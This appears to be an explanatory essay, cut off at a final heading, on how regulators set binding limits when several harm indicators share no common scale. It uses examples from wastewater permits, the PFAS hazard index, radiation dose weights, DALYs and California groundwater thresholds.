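# Setting binding safety limits when several indicators cannot be compared on one scale

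## What a binding limit is when several indicators count

A safety limit caps an activity at the point where the harm it does becomes unacceptable. Most activities do more than one kind of harm, and the harms often have little in common except their source. Wastewater from a factory can deplete a river's oxygen, poison its fish with ammonia and warm the water. Releasing a new AI model may make biological weapons easier to build and cyberattacks cheaper to carry out. The regulator or company setting the limit has to use several measurements to make one decision, such as how much the factory may discharge or whether to release the model. This would be mostly arithmetic if everyone agreed how many degrees of warming are as bad as a milligram of ammonia, but usually there is no such agreement.

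### Comparing limits through the lever

Suppose a plant discharges wastewater into a river. At 120 units a day, the oxygen in the water falls to the lowest level the regulator accepts. Ammonia reaches its permitted maximum at 90 units, and temperature at 150. The plant may discharge at most 90 units a day, because anything more breaks the ammonia rule, even if oxygen and temperature are within their limits.

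An *indicator* is a measured quantity that represents one kind of harm, such as the concentration of ammonia. A *limit* is the value that the indicator may not pass, so the ammonia limit is set in milligrams per litre. The figure of 90 units is that limit translated into the *lever*, which is what the decision-maker controls, in this case the volume of discharge. The *binding limit* is the one the plant reaches first as its discharge grows. Relaxing that limit alone would allow the plant to discharge more. The table shows what happens when the regulator changes one limit at a time.

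| Change | Oxygen allows | Ammonia allows | Temperature allows | Plant may discharge | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 90 | 150 | 90 | Ammonia |
| Stricter temperature limit | 120 | 90 | 130 | 90 | Ammonia |
| Much stricter temperature limit | 120 | 90 | 80 | 80 | Temperature |
| Looser ammonia limit | 120 | 140 | 150 | 120 | Oxygen |

Tightening the temperature limit to 130 gives the river nothing, since the plant was never going to get that far. At 80 the temperature limit takes over and the ammonia limit goes idle. Loosening the ammonia limit by 50 units gains the plant only 30, because oxygen is next in line. (A tie is an awkward case. If ammonia and oxygen both allow 90, relaxing either one alone changes nothing, and the regulator would have to relax both.)

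Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ be the largest discharges that respect each of the three limits on its own. If each harm increases with the discharge, the plant respects all three limits exactly when its discharge is no larger than the smallest of these numbers. This calculation never compares degrees with milligrams. If the regulator recorded the temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, *c*₃ would not change.

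Harms that can't be compared directly can still be compared by how much of the lever each one allows. With one lever, the most protective indicator is the one that allows the least of it. This may not be the indicator of the worst harm. Ammonia may be the least serious of the river's problems and still set the binding limit, simply because the plant produces so much of it.

US water regulators routinely make this translation. A training webcast from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015) works through the case of a town sewage plant that has to cap the amount of one pollutant entering its sewers. The treated water may carry at most 0.05 milligrams per litre into the river. The pollutant starts to inhibit the bacteria that treat the sewage at 5 milligrams per litre, and the digester that breaks down the leftover sludge at 55. Each of these three criteria is converted into pounds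 of pollutant arriving per day. The river criterion allows a little over 4 pounds a day in the outflow, and since the plant removes 85% of what comes in, it can accept 27.83 pounds. Similar calculations give 490.58 pounds for the bacteria and 70.15 for the digester. The plant's maximum is the smallest figure, 27.83 pounds a day, because it meets all three criteria.

The digester's limit of 55 allows about a seventh as much pollutant as the bacteria's limit of 5, because everything the plant removes from the water ends up in a small flow of sludge. Comparing the two numbers alone would make the bacteria's limit look stricter.

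The same mistake is possible when two limits concern a single pollutant and share a unit. EPA's *WQBELs Part IV* (2021), a course for officials who write discharge permits, gives an example with an acute criterion, averaged over one hour, and a chronic criterion, averaged over four days. Working back from the river to the pipe gives a cap of 1.8 milligrams per litre for the acute criterion and 1.5 for the chronic one. The acute criterion binds even though its cap is higher, because a plant's output varies from day to day and a cap on short peaks is harder to meet than a cap on a four-day average. The course calculates that the plant's long-term average would have to be 0.58 milligrams per litre to stay under the acute cap 99% of the time, and 0.79 to do the same for the chronic cap.

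Once the limits are in the same terms, checking only the strictest is often enough. Under guidance from West Virginia's environmental regulator, the DEP, permit writers don't have to set a water-quality limit on a toxic pollutant if the discharge is unlikely to exceed the strictest applicable standard.

Indicators can also interact. ORSANCO (2019), the interstate commission that sets standards for the Ohio River, sets ammonia criteria that vary with acidity and temperature, so a discharge that warms the water can also shift the ammonia limit. If the plant controls only one setting, the regulator can work out the ammonia allowance at whatever temperature the discharge produces. If the plant can also choose how far to cool its wastewater, ammonia may bind at one combination of settings and temperature at another, so there may be no single most protective indicator.

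### Rules that need an exchange rate

An *aggregation rule* turns the results on several indicators into one decision or grade. Capping the plant at the smallest allowance applies the *worst-of rule*, under which the worst result determines the outcome. In European water law, this rule is called "one-out, all-out". The main alternative is a *compensatory rule*, such as an average, which lets a good result on one indicator offset a bad result on another.

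Suppose the plant discharges 100 units. This uses 83% of its oxygen allowance, 67% of its temperature allowance and 111% of its ammonia allowance. The plant fails under the worst-of rule because it exceeds its ammonia allowance. It passes under an averaging rule because the average of the three figures is 87%. It would still pass at about 115 units, when it would be 28% over its ammonia allowance.

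Using the average assumes that one percent of the ammonia allowance matters exactly as much as one percent of the temperature allowance. This sets an exchange rate between the harms that nobody has argued for, and weighting the indicators differently would only replace it with another. The worst-of rule has other faults, but it doesn't need an exchange rate.

### No common unit, or no ranking at all

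Indicators are *non-commensurable* when their units have no accepted exchange rate. Philosophers have long discussed this idea, but the philosopher Ruth Chang remarks that they have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas" (Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*).

Two of those ideas matter for setting limits, and Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays separates them. In her usage, items are incommensurable if no common scale of units can measure them precisely. The Pythagoreans found the first case in geometry, where they could not express the ratio of a regular pentagon's diameter to its side in whole numbers. Items are incomparable if no positive statement about how they compare is true, whether that one is better or worse, that they are equal, or anything else. Items can be incommensurable without being incomparable. Chang points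 out that one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, in the revision by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), uses "incommensurable" differently. It calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. That is a much stronger claim than saying they lack a common unit. The usual argument for it starts from an example by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So they are not equally good.

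Some philosophers object that one career may be better and we just don't know enough to tell. Others, including John Broome, hold that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and that careers like these are borderline cases. Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but she thinks they can still be compared. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par", which she illustrates with the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

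A regulator can leave this dispute open because the different ways of combining indicators require different degrees of comparability. She needs a common unit to average ammonia and warming, since she has to know how much of one makes up for how much of the other. She needs only a ranking to deal with the worse harm first. She doesn't need a common unit or a ranking to find the binding limit when there is one lever.

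Incommensurability, the lack of a common unit, matters more for setting binding limits than it does in Chang's account. She regards incomparability as more significant, partly because methods such as cost-benefit analysis seem able to work without a precise unit. Perhaps they can, but an average needs numbers, and a ranking of harms alone doesn't supply them.

Chang also points out that every comparison is a comparison in some respect. Oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy, but saying that they are simply better is incomplete. Likewise, the ammonia limit is stricter than the temperature limit in how much discharge it allows. This does not mean that ammonia is the more serious harm, or that the regulator has found a way to weigh the two harms against each other.

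Under the worst-of rule, the regulator does not have to trade ammonia against temperature, but the rule takes each limit as given. Somebody still had to decide how much ammonia in the river was too much, either by weighing dead fish against the plant's output or by refusing to make that comparison.

The lack of an exchange rate also doesn't explain every use of the worst-of rule. The Stanford entry describes what the philosopher James Griffin called trumping, where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. It notes that both values can still be measured precisely. Similarly, a regulator might know how much cooling would make up for a given excess of ammonia and still refuse the trade.

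### Gates and triggers

Limits in law and company policy take two main forms. A *gate* is a condition an activity must meet before it may go ahead. A *trigger* is a condition that, once met, creates a duty, such as installing better treatment or notifying the regulator.

The US permit system contains both a gate and a trigger. The gate is the requirement, described in EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010), that the limits in a final permit ensure the discharge meets all applicable standards. The trigger determines when a permit must include a water-quality limit. Under the federal regulation, which the EPA course quotes, a single standard is enough to create that duty, which arises once a pollutant has a "reasonable potential" to push the river past "any state water quality standard", or help push it there.

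A gate that opens only when all indicators pass and a trigger that fires when any indicator fails express the same rule. If oxygen, ammonia and temperature must all pass for the gate to open, it stays shut when at least one fails, which is exactly when the trigger fires. This equivalence between "not all pass" and "at least one fails" is an instance of De Morgan's law. For the plant, the gate shuts and the trigger fires just above 90 units.

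Suppose instead that the duty to install better treatment starts only when the plant exceeds all three limits. The duty then starts above 150 units, the limit set by the most lenient indicator. Under a *counting rule*, where the duty starts when the plant exceeds at least two of the three limits, it would start above 120. Requiring "all" therefore makes a gate strict but a trigger lax, so anyone reading a statute has to check which of the two it is before judging how protective the wording is. If a legislature adds an indicator to the list, the rule can only become stricter when any one indicator can set off the trigger, and can only become looser when all of them are needed.

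The gate and the trigger are equivalent only if someone has measured everything. If nobody has taken the river's temperature, the gate stays shut because nobody has shown that the plant passes, but the trigger doesn't fire because nobody has shown that it fails. The phrase "reasonable potential" in the US regulation partly closes this gap by letting a permit writer act on a projection without waiting for the river to exceed the standard.

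When only one thing can be adjusted, the most protective indicator is easy to find. Whether that indicator should set the limit is a separate question. A single limit set too low on thin evidence will restrict the whole activity, even if results on every other indicator are excellent. Averaging the indicators avoids this problem, but a river full of dead fish could then pass because its water is cool and well oxygenated.

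## Deciding whether the indicators can share one scale

Several indicators fit on one scale if they measure the same harm, their effects add, and there is an accepted rate for converting between them. The regulator can then add them up and limit the total.

Two pesticides that poison fish in the same way contribute to one harm. Their effects add if half a lethal dose of one combined with half a lethal dose of the other is lethal. The exchange rate between them is their relative potency, which toxicologists can measure. If one pesticide is ten times as toxic as the other, a milligram of it counts as ten milligrams of the other, and the regulator can limit the weighted total.

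Indicators of the same harm can't always be added together. If two gauges measure the same ammonia, adding their readings counts it twice. One chemical may also block another's effect. The regulator then has to know their joint effect before she can limit it, and if she doesn't know it, each indicator needs its own limit.

Somebody has to decide how many dead fish matter as much as one cancer among swimmers, because no experiment can determine the exchange rate between different kinds of harm. A rate counts as accepted when a body with authority over the limit has adopted it and the people affected broadly go along with it. The regulator can then convert the harms to one scale and add them. Without an accepted rate, she has to keep the limits separate.

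Adding indicators that measure separate harms can make a limit needlessly strict. The wastewater plant's three limits allow 90, 120 and 150 units a day, so under the worst-of rule it may discharge 90. If the regulator instead added up the shares of each allowance as though they were one harm, the plant would have to stop at about 38 units, with less than half of each allowance used.

### Adding up a chemical mixture

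Toxicologists use a *hazard index* to judge mixtures of chemicals whose effects they expect to add. They divide the concentration of each chemical by its own reference level, at or below which they expect no harm, and add up the ratios:

HI = C₁/R₁ + C₂/R₂ + … + Cₙ/Rₙ

The mixture passes if the index is no more than 1. The division removes the units and scales each chemical by its potency.

EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) applies this method to tap water. PFAS are long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in products such as stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foams. The index covers four of them, and the table shows the calculation for an invented water sample.

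| Chemical | Reference level (ng/L) | Concentration (ng/L) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFHxS | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| PFNA | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| HFPO-DA ("GenX") | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| PFBS | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Hazard index | | | 1.85 |

Every chemical is below its own reference level, so the sample would pass under the worst-of rule, but it fails on the index. Summing is always at least as strict as the worst-of rule, because ratios can't be negative and their sum is therefore never smaller than the largest of them.

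A cleaner sample, with concentrations of 5, 4, 3 and 100, gives 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 1.25. Under the formula this is also a breach, even though no chemical exceeds its own level, but in practice it might pass. EPA explains in *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) that a water system would not exceed the PFHxS limit of 10 until its level reached 15, because the limit has only one significant figure. The index limit of 1 also has one significant figure, and 1.25 would round to 1.

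Like an average, the index allows some trading. A water supplier that removes 3 nanograms of PFHxS can let in 3 more of PFNA. But the four ratios in the table average 0.46, which would pass a rule that capped the average at 1, and such a rule would let the sum reach 4. Whether to add or average depends on how the chemicals act in the body. If their effects add, dividing the total by four does not reduce the risk.

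EPA also set separate limits of 10 nanograms per litre for PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA, but none for PFBS. The final rule applies the index only when at least two of the four chemicals are present, so the separate limits cover water that contains one of the first three on its own. If the index always applied, these limits would be redundant, because water with an index of 1 or less already meets them.

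### How the chemicals get their exchange rate

The reference levels set each chemical's weight relative to the others. Because the level is 10 for HFPO-DA and 2,000 for PFBS, one nanogram of HFPO-DA counts as much as 200 nanograms of PFBS.

EPA starts from a safe dose, the amount a person could take in daily for a lifetime without expected harm. It assigns 20% of that dose to drinking water, because people also take in PFAS from sources such as food and dust, and divides the result by how much water people drink per kilogram of body weight. For HFPO-DA, the safe dose is 3 nanograms per kilogram a day, and EPA uses the water intake of lactating women who drink a lot, 0.0469 litres per kilogram a day. The result is 3 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0469, or about 12.8 nanograms per litre. For PFBS, a safe dose of 300 and an intake of 0.0354 give about 1,695 nanograms per litre.

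Rounding those values to one significant figure gives the published levels of 10 for HFPO-DA and 2,000 for PFBS. It also raises the PFBS equivalent of one nanogram of HFPO-DA from about 130 nanograms to 200, an increase of about half.

Toxicologists calculate the safe doses by dividing results from animal studies by uncertainty factors, which cover differences between animals and people, short studies and missing data. For HFPO-DA and PFHxS these factors multiply to 3,000, the most that EPA's guidelines permit. Some commenters on the rule thought this too uncertain a basis for regulation. EPA answered that it had used a factor of 3,000 before, including for its drinking-water goal for thallium. That is a fair defence of the individual limits, but when the chemicals are added together in the index, one can count heavily either because it is very toxic or because few people have studied it.

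### Do the effects of PFAS add?

The reference level for HFPO-DA is based on liver damage in mice, while the levels for PFHxS and PFBS are based on thyroid changes in rats and mice. This makes it less obvious that the four chemicals do the same harm.

EPA argues that the four PFAS can share one scale because they all disturb thyroid hormones, the liver, the immune system and development, among other functions, though at different doses. The agency concludes from studies of PFAS and other chemicals that substances with similar effects should be treated as additive unless data show otherwise.

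Some commenters objected that similar effects don't justify adding chemicals together unless they also work through the same biological mechanism. EPA's 2000 guidance on mixtures treats a shared mechanism as the best basis for adding, but also allows for similarity at other levels, such as damage to the same organ. The agency replied that data on mechanisms are limited or missing for many PFAS, and that its outside scientific advisers had supported the approach.

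Other commenters accepted that the effects add up but wanted a separate index for each organ. A liver index would divide each chemical's concentration by the level at which it starts to threaten the liver, and a thyroid index would do the same for the thyroid. EPA's general index uses the level for each chemical's most sensitive effect, in whatever organ that occurs, so it can overstate the danger to any single organ. The organ-by-organ version is a better measure of shared harm, but it needs a safe dose for every chemical in every organ, which toxicologists often lack for little-studied chemicals. EPA called the general index the "most practical approach" that would satisfy the statute.

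EPA's evidence that the chemicals have similar effects is stronger than its evidence that the effects add exactly as the formula assumes. The rest of its case is precautionary, and the statute supports this by requiring a health goal with an adequate margin of safety. If the effects don't add, the index is too strict, by at most a factor of four for four chemicals. If they do add, separate levels alone would have allowed water to carry almost four times the safe combined dose. Neither approach would be protective enough if the chemicals amplify one another.

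### The index in court

EPA has since sought to withdraw the index, but on procedural grounds. In May 2025, under a new administration, it announced that it intended to rescind the index and the separate limits for PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA, while keeping the rule's limits for two other chemicals, PFOA and PFOS. Water utilities and industry groups had already challenged the rule in court, and that September EPA asked the judges to strike down the parts it planned to rescind.

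In January 2026, three appeals judges unanimously refused EPA's bid to pull back PFAS drinking water limits, writing that the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action" (Snider, 2026, *Appeals court rebuffs EPA's bid to pull back PFAS drinking water limits*). In March the court also refused a request to split off the dispute over the index and put it on hold.

EPA then began a formal repeal in May 2026. It now argues that the statute requires a final decision to regulate a contaminant before the agency may propose a limit for it. In 2023, EPA issued its preliminary decision and its proposed limits on the same day. EPA did not reassess the health findings in the repeal proposal or ask for comments on them.

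In their reply brief, two associations of water utilities, AMWA and AWWA (2026), contest the Hazard Index separately from the procedural error, so the judges may still have to consider the index. The court heard oral argument on 18 September 2026, according to the timeline in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, and had not ruled by early October. Under the 2024 rule, water systems have until April 2029 to comply.

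EPA never included PFOA and PFOS in the hazard index, which combines four other chemicals. It classes both as likely to cause cancer and found no dose below which the risk disappears, so its health goal for each is zero. A hazard index divides each chemical's concentration by its reference level, so it can't include a chemical whose reference level is zero. EPA instead gave PFOA and PFOS separate enforceable limits of 4 nanograms per litre each, taking into account what treatment plants can achieve.

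### One radiation dose, with exceptions

Radiation protection also combines a common scale with separate limits, but its common scale covers harms that are plainly different. Radiation in the lungs can cause lung cancer, and in the bone marrow it can cause leukaemia. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow in some version, converts the doses to different organs into a single *effective dose*:

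E = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + … + wₙHₙ

Here *H* is the dose to an organ in millisieverts, adjusted for the type of radiation, and *w* is the organ's tissue weight. In the ICRP's 2007 recommendations, the lungs have a weight of 0.12, the thyroid 0.04 and the skin 0.01. The weights add up to 1, so when every organ receives the same dose, the effective dose equals that dose. A worker who receives 50 millisieverts to the lungs and 100 to the thyroid has an effective dose of 6 + 4 = 10 millisieverts. The recommended limit for workers is 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years.

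The weights reflect how often radiation causes cancer in each organ, how often that cancer kills, and how many years of life it takes. Comparing a fatal cancer with a curable one requires a value judgement, which the ICRP made and national regulators adopted. Adding the weighted doses also requires the biological assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at small doses.

A limit on effective dose alone does not adequately protect the skin. If radiation reached only a worker's skin, which has a weight of 0.01, the skin could receive 2,000 millisieverts before the effective dose reached 20 millisieverts. The ICRP's separate limit for skin is 500 millisieverts a year, a quarter of that amount.

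A small burn is even harder to detect on the common scale, because the tissue weight applies to the average dose over all the skin, roughly 18,000 square centimetres in an adult. If a technician handling a radioactive source receives 20,000 millisieverts on one square centimetre of a fingertip, enough to burn it, the average over all the skin is only about 1.1 millisieverts. That adds about 0.011 millisieverts to the effective dose, less than a typical chest X-ray. The ICRP therefore applies the skin limit to the average dose over any single square centimetre, however little skin is exposed.

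Giving the skin a larger weight wouldn't solve the problem. With a weight of 0.04, a uniform skin dose of 500 would bring the effective dose to 20, but smaller doses would count as four times the cancer risk that the ICRP assigns to them. The burned fingertip would still add very little to the effective dose. Burns occur only above a certain dose, and a scale that rises in proportion to dose can't represent that threshold.

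The lens of the eye has its own limit for a similar reason. The main danger is cataract, which is not a cancer, and the lens has no tissue weight. In 2011, after evidence that cataracts could form at lower doses than it had thought, the ICRP cut the limit for workers from 150 millisieverts a year to 20, averaged over five years, without having to revise any tissue weights.

The result is a worst-of rule in which one indicator, the effective dose, is itself a sum. Within that sum, a low dose to one of a worker's organs can offset a high dose to another, but a low effective dose can't make up for an excessive dose to the eye or the skin.

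### Money and years of healthy life

Some scales are designed to cover almost any harm. The *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY, measures lost health by adding the years people lose through early death to the years they live with an illness, weighted by its severity. A death 35 years early counts as 35 DALYs, and ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 count as two.

A money scale can cover more indicators, because economists can also price dead fish and lost production. They often price deaths by looking at how much people accept in return for small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life.

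The main argument for a shared scale is that regulators trade harms against each other even without one. A regulator who spends $50 million per death avoided on one pollutant, while refusing to spend $1 million per death avoided on another, could save more people with the same money. She may not notice until someone puts both policies on one scale. A scale that covered every indicator would also remove the problem of finding the binding limit, because regulators would weigh a single indicator, total damage, against the benefits of the activity.

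The exchange rates are much less settled than a shared unit makes them appear. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study, which uses DALYs to compare causes of ill health worldwide, derive their severity weights largely from surveys about short descriptions of each condition. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 in the 2010 edition to 0.215 in the 2013 edition after the researchers revised its description, although the condition itself had not changed. There is also a moral objection to applying the weights to people whose lives planners might save, because an extra year for a deaf person would count for less than an extra year for a hearing person. DALYs measure only human health, so they exclude harm to the fish.

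Prices based on what people will pay or accept depend partly on how much money they have, so the same risk can look cheaper to impose on the poor. (Some AI developers try something less ambitious, a common severity level for different kinds of harm, which matches the harms at one point without pricing everything above and below it.)

The PFAS rule shows how much a money total can depend on what goes into it. EPA estimated that the rule would prevent 9,614 deaths and 29,858 illnesses over the following decades. It put the benefits at $1,549.40 million a year and the costs at $1,548.64 million, a surplus of $0.76 million, or about 0.05% of the costs. That surplus is far smaller than the cost increases EPA found in its own checks. Treating water for the chemicals whose national occurrence it couldn't estimate well would add around 5% to the costs, and sending all the treatment waste to hazardous-waste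 facilities would add 7%.

The discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one, also matters. EPA used 2% a year in 2024, but an executive order now directs agencies to use 3% and 7%. At 2%, a death avoided in 30 years counts 55% as much as one avoided today, compared with only 13% at 7%. The costs hardly change, at $1,546 million and $1,554 million under the new rates, so the surplus probably depends on which rate the government of the day prefers.

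Harms without a dollar value are a bigger difficulty. EPA could not put a value on some effects, including damage to the immune and hormone systems. US law lets the agency count the benefits of avoiding such harms when it decides whether a drinking-water limit is worth its cost, and in 2024 EPA relied on those benefits to justify the rule. But a comparison of dollar totals leaves them out. EPA estimates that repealing the PFHxS limit would save $11.6 million a year and give up $6.7 million in benefits. The $6.7 million is the value of the extra PFOA and PFOS that treatment plants would have removed while filtering out PFHxS. The calculation counts the harm done by PFHxS itself, which was the reason for the limit, as zero.

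## Writing a separate limit for each indicator

A regulator who can't put her indicators on one scale has to write a separate limit for each, in whatever units suit it. This lets her limit even a harm that has no dollar value. She has to justify each number by the harm it prevents and check that the limits work together.

California asks local agencies to do this for groundwater. In parts of the state, farms and towns pump groundwater faster than rain and rivers replace it, so shallow wells run dry and in some places the land sinks. The Sustainable Groundwater Management Act of 2014 requires local agencies to write plans for the state's more important groundwater basins and gives them 20 years to make each basin sustainable. The state's Department of Water Resources reviews the plans. If it finds a plan inadequate, the State Water Resources Control Board can put the basin on probation. Most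 pumpers then have to report how much they take and pay fees. If the agencies haven't fixed the plan after at least a year, the Board can impose its own temporary plan.

### Six harms and their thresholds

The Act lists six effects of pumping, which the state calls sustainability indicators. An effect becomes an *undesirable result* when it is "significant and unreasonable", and a single undesirable result makes a basin unsustainable. Clean water and stable land don't make up for too many dry wells, so the Act applies the worst-of rule across the six.

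Local agencies decide what damage is significant and unreasonable in their own basin. The California Department of Water Resources' *Sustainable Management Criteria Best Management Practice* (2017), a guide for these agencies, has them first describe the damage in words, such as sinking land near a canal or domestic wells losing capacity across the basin. They then turn the description into numbers.

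The main number is the limit, which the law calls a *minimum threshold*. An undesirable result may follow if an indicator goes beyond this value. "Minimum" suits groundwater levels, which must not fall too low, but the threshold for sinking land is a maximum. The California Code of Regulations' *Minimum Thresholds* prescribes a different metric for each indicator.

| Indicator | What the threshold measures |
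|---|---|
| Groundwater levels | Height of the water at a monitoring well |
| Groundwater storage | Total volume that users can withdraw from the basin |
| Seawater intrusion | Position of a line joining points of equal chloride concentration |
| Water quality | Number of supply wells, volume of water or position of a line where pollutants exceed a chosen concentration |
| Land subsidence (sinking) | Rate and extent of sinking |
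| Connected surface water | Rate or volume of water that pumping draws from rivers and streams |

The storage threshold is already an amount of pumping, which agencies can limit directly. The other five thresholds describe the state of the basin, so someone has to work out how much pumping each one allows. The Act defines a basin's *sustainable yield* as the most that users can pump each year without causing any undesirable result. Agencies have to estimate it, but the guide warns that keeping pumping below the estimate doesn't prove that a basin is sustainable. To prove that, agencies have to show that none of the six harms has become an undesirable result.

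Each indicator also has a *measurable objective*, the condition the agency wants the basin to reach within 20 years. *Measurable Objectives*, in the California Code of Regulations, requires the objective to use the same metric and monitoring sites as the threshold and to leave a reasonable margin for bad years. If the threshold at a well is a water level 100 feet above sea level and the objective is 150 feet, the water can drop 50 feet from the objective during a drought before it reaches the threshold. Targets at five-year intervals let the state check progress.

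Each agency decides which combination of exceedances counts as an undesirable result, and one well below its threshold may not be enough. In an example from the state's guide, a basin has eight monitoring wells, and the agency declares an undesirable result when three or more fall below their thresholds. A simple count can miss a severe local problem. The guide compares a basin where half the wells are below their thresholds with one where a single well is 800 feet below. Both probably have an undesirable result, so the definition should cover both. A strict threshold offers little protection if the agency ignores exceedances until they are widespread.

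### Making the thresholds fit together

The regulation requires six explanations for each threshold. An agency must first justify the number with data and acknowledge what it doesn't know. For example, if it sets a water level to protect domestic wells, it should find out how deep the nearby ones are. It must also explain how the threshold relates to the other indicators' thresholds, how it avoids harming neighbouring basins, and what it means for people who use the water or own the land. If the threshold differs from an existing legal standard, such as a drinking-water limit, the agency must explain why. Finally, it must say how it will measure the indicator.

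Explaining how the thresholds relate is the most demanding part, because the agency has to show that conditions at each threshold will avoid undesirable results for every indicator, including those the threshold wasn't set for.

Suppose domestic wells in a basin start to fail when the water has dropped 60 feet, but the land starts to sink seriously at 40. A groundwater-level threshold at 60 feet would protect the wells but fail the state's test, because the land would already have sunk by the time the water dropped that far. The agency would have to tighten the threshold to less than 40 feet.

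Even in a basin with a good subsidence threshold, a groundwater-level threshold that takes subsidence into account is useful because it can stop the pumping earlier. Clay layers can keep compacting for years after the water in them has dropped, so when the land reaches its subsidence threshold, more sinking may be unavoidable. Most of the sinking is also permanent. The California Department of Water Resources' *Draft Subsidence BMP* (2025) has separate sections on this residual sinking and on setting groundwater-level thresholds with subsidence in mind.

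To leave out a harm, an agency needs evidence that the harm is absent and unlikely to occur, but not proof that it will never occur. An agency in an inland basin can usually leave out seawater intrusion. The state's guide says that a few years of stable groundwater levels are not enough evidence to leave out subsidence.

### When groundwater level can stand in for another harm

Measuring all six indicators is expensive, and groundwater level is the easiest to measure. The regulation therefore lets an agency use groundwater level as a *proxy* for another indicator if there is adequate evidence that it is a reasonable substitute.

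The guide describes two ways to do this for subsidence. An agency can use a single groundwater-level threshold if it shows that the threshold is strict enough to prevent both dry wells and serious sinking. Or it can identify the areas prone to sinking and set groundwater-level thresholds there solely to control subsidence. In the guide's example of the second approach, the agency has shown that the land will not permanently sink further as long as the water stays above its historical low. This is because clay already compressed during an earlier low tends to resist further compaction until the water drops below that level.

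The guide calls for a "significant correlation" between groundwater levels and the other metric. A correlation is weak evidence by itself. If the land sank exactly one inch for every ten feet the water fell, the correlation would be perfect, but a threshold 200 feet down would still permit 20 inches of sinking. The agency also needs to show that the other harm stays acceptable whenever the water is above the threshold. To do that, it has to understand the local clay and know what stands on top of it.

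Groundwater level can be a poor proxy even for people losing their water, the harm it seems to measure directly. According to Self-Help Enterprises (2019), a community organisation in the Central Valley, household wells and those of small water systems there are generally less than 200 feet deep, while large irrigation, dairy and city wells can reach 3,500 feet. With a threshold 400 feet down, a large farm could still have water after every household well nearby had gone dry, so the limit could protect some users' supply but not others'.

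### Limits copied from a forecast

The Tulare Lake basin covers about 840 square miles of mostly farmland in the southern Central Valley and has nearly 146,000 residents. The California State Water Resources Control Board's *Tulare Lake Subbasin Probationary Hearing Final Staff Report* (2024) describes how the basin's five local agencies wrote their thresholds and why the state rejected them.

For their first plan, in 2020, the agencies forecast where groundwater levels would be in 2035 if everyone kept pumping as usual. They made those levels their objectives for 2040 and put the thresholds about 50 feet lower. On average, the thresholds were 73 feet below the levels measured in 2017. The agencies didn't estimate how many wells would be dry by then. They would declare an undesirable result only after 45% of monitoring sites had been below their thresholds for three consecutive years.

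Limits of this kind require almost nothing. The agencies defined the objective as business as usual, so they can meet it without changing anything, and the threshold can bind only if things go worse than forecast. In January 2022, the Department found the plan incomplete and told the agencies to start from the loss of water supply they wanted to prevent.

The agencies had set the subsidence limits in the same way. The objective was the average sinking forecast for 2035 and the threshold was the maximum forecast for 2070, assuming nobody acted to slow it. In a revised plan of July 2022, they extrapolated from the sinking that satellites measured between 2016 and 2022 and allowed for the effect of their planned projects, such as ponds to refill the aquifer. The Board's staff objected that a threshold is supposed to test whether the projects are sufficient. If an agency sets the threshold at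 what it expects its projects to achieve, the projects pass automatically.

The revised plan's water-quality thresholds have a subtler version of the problem. Each pollutant's threshold was the higher of the drinking-water standard and the highest concentration recorded at or near the well between 2000 and January 2020. If a well had once tested at twice the standard for arsenic, its arsenic limit became twice the standard.

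Starting from existing pollution is defensible, because the Act doesn't require agencies to undo damage from before 2015 and it would be odd to declare a new breach over an old problem. But the agencies counted pollution from five years after that date. They also used the worst reading at each well, so water that was usually much cleaner could deteriorate to that level without breaching a limit.

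### A threshold that leaves out the shallow wells

The revised plan replaced the forecast of groundwater levels with an analysis of how deep people's wells were. This was closer to what the state had asked for, but most of the new thresholds allowed the water to fall further than the old ones had.

The plan divided most of the basin into three layers. In the shallowest, which extends about 100 feet down, the agencies set the threshold at the bottom of the aquifer, so the aquifer could empty completely without crossing it. Up to 377 household or public supply wells drew on that layer. In the middle layer, down to about 700 feet, the agencies chose thresholds meant to protect 90% of household and public wells. They claimed the same protection for the deepest layer, where the thresholds were on average 196 feet lower than in the first plan.

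The figure of 90% for the middle layer depended on which wells the agencies counted. They left out wells less than 200 feet deep and drilled before 2000, which removed 627 of 2,048 wells. They argued that owners had probably abandoned or deepened most of these as the water fell. The Department pointed out that, according to the plan, a well in the basin could last up to 30 years, so a cutoff of about 22 years was hard to justify. The agencies also left out irrigation and industrial wells, which made it unclear whether damage to a small farm's well would count.

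The Board's staff made their own calculation by comparing the thresholds with the recorded depths of wells across the basin. If the water fell to the thresholds, 650 of 2,080 household wells (31%) and 12 of 53 public supply wells would be dry. Almost every well in the shallowest layer would fail. The true number would probably be higher because the state's records are incomplete.

The agencies gave up on the shallow aquifer because they considered it unreliable, attributed changes in its water levels to lack of recharge rather than pumping, and did not want people to depend on it for drinking water. They also proposed to help affected owners, for instance by deepening their wells. Such help can justify a looser threshold if it arrives before the tap runs dry, because a household with a new well has lost much less than one with no water. However, the plan had only a framework for this help,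 without a claims process detailed enough for the state to assess. Deepening a well can also bring it into polluted water, so the remedy for one indicator may worsen another.

### Indicators left without a number

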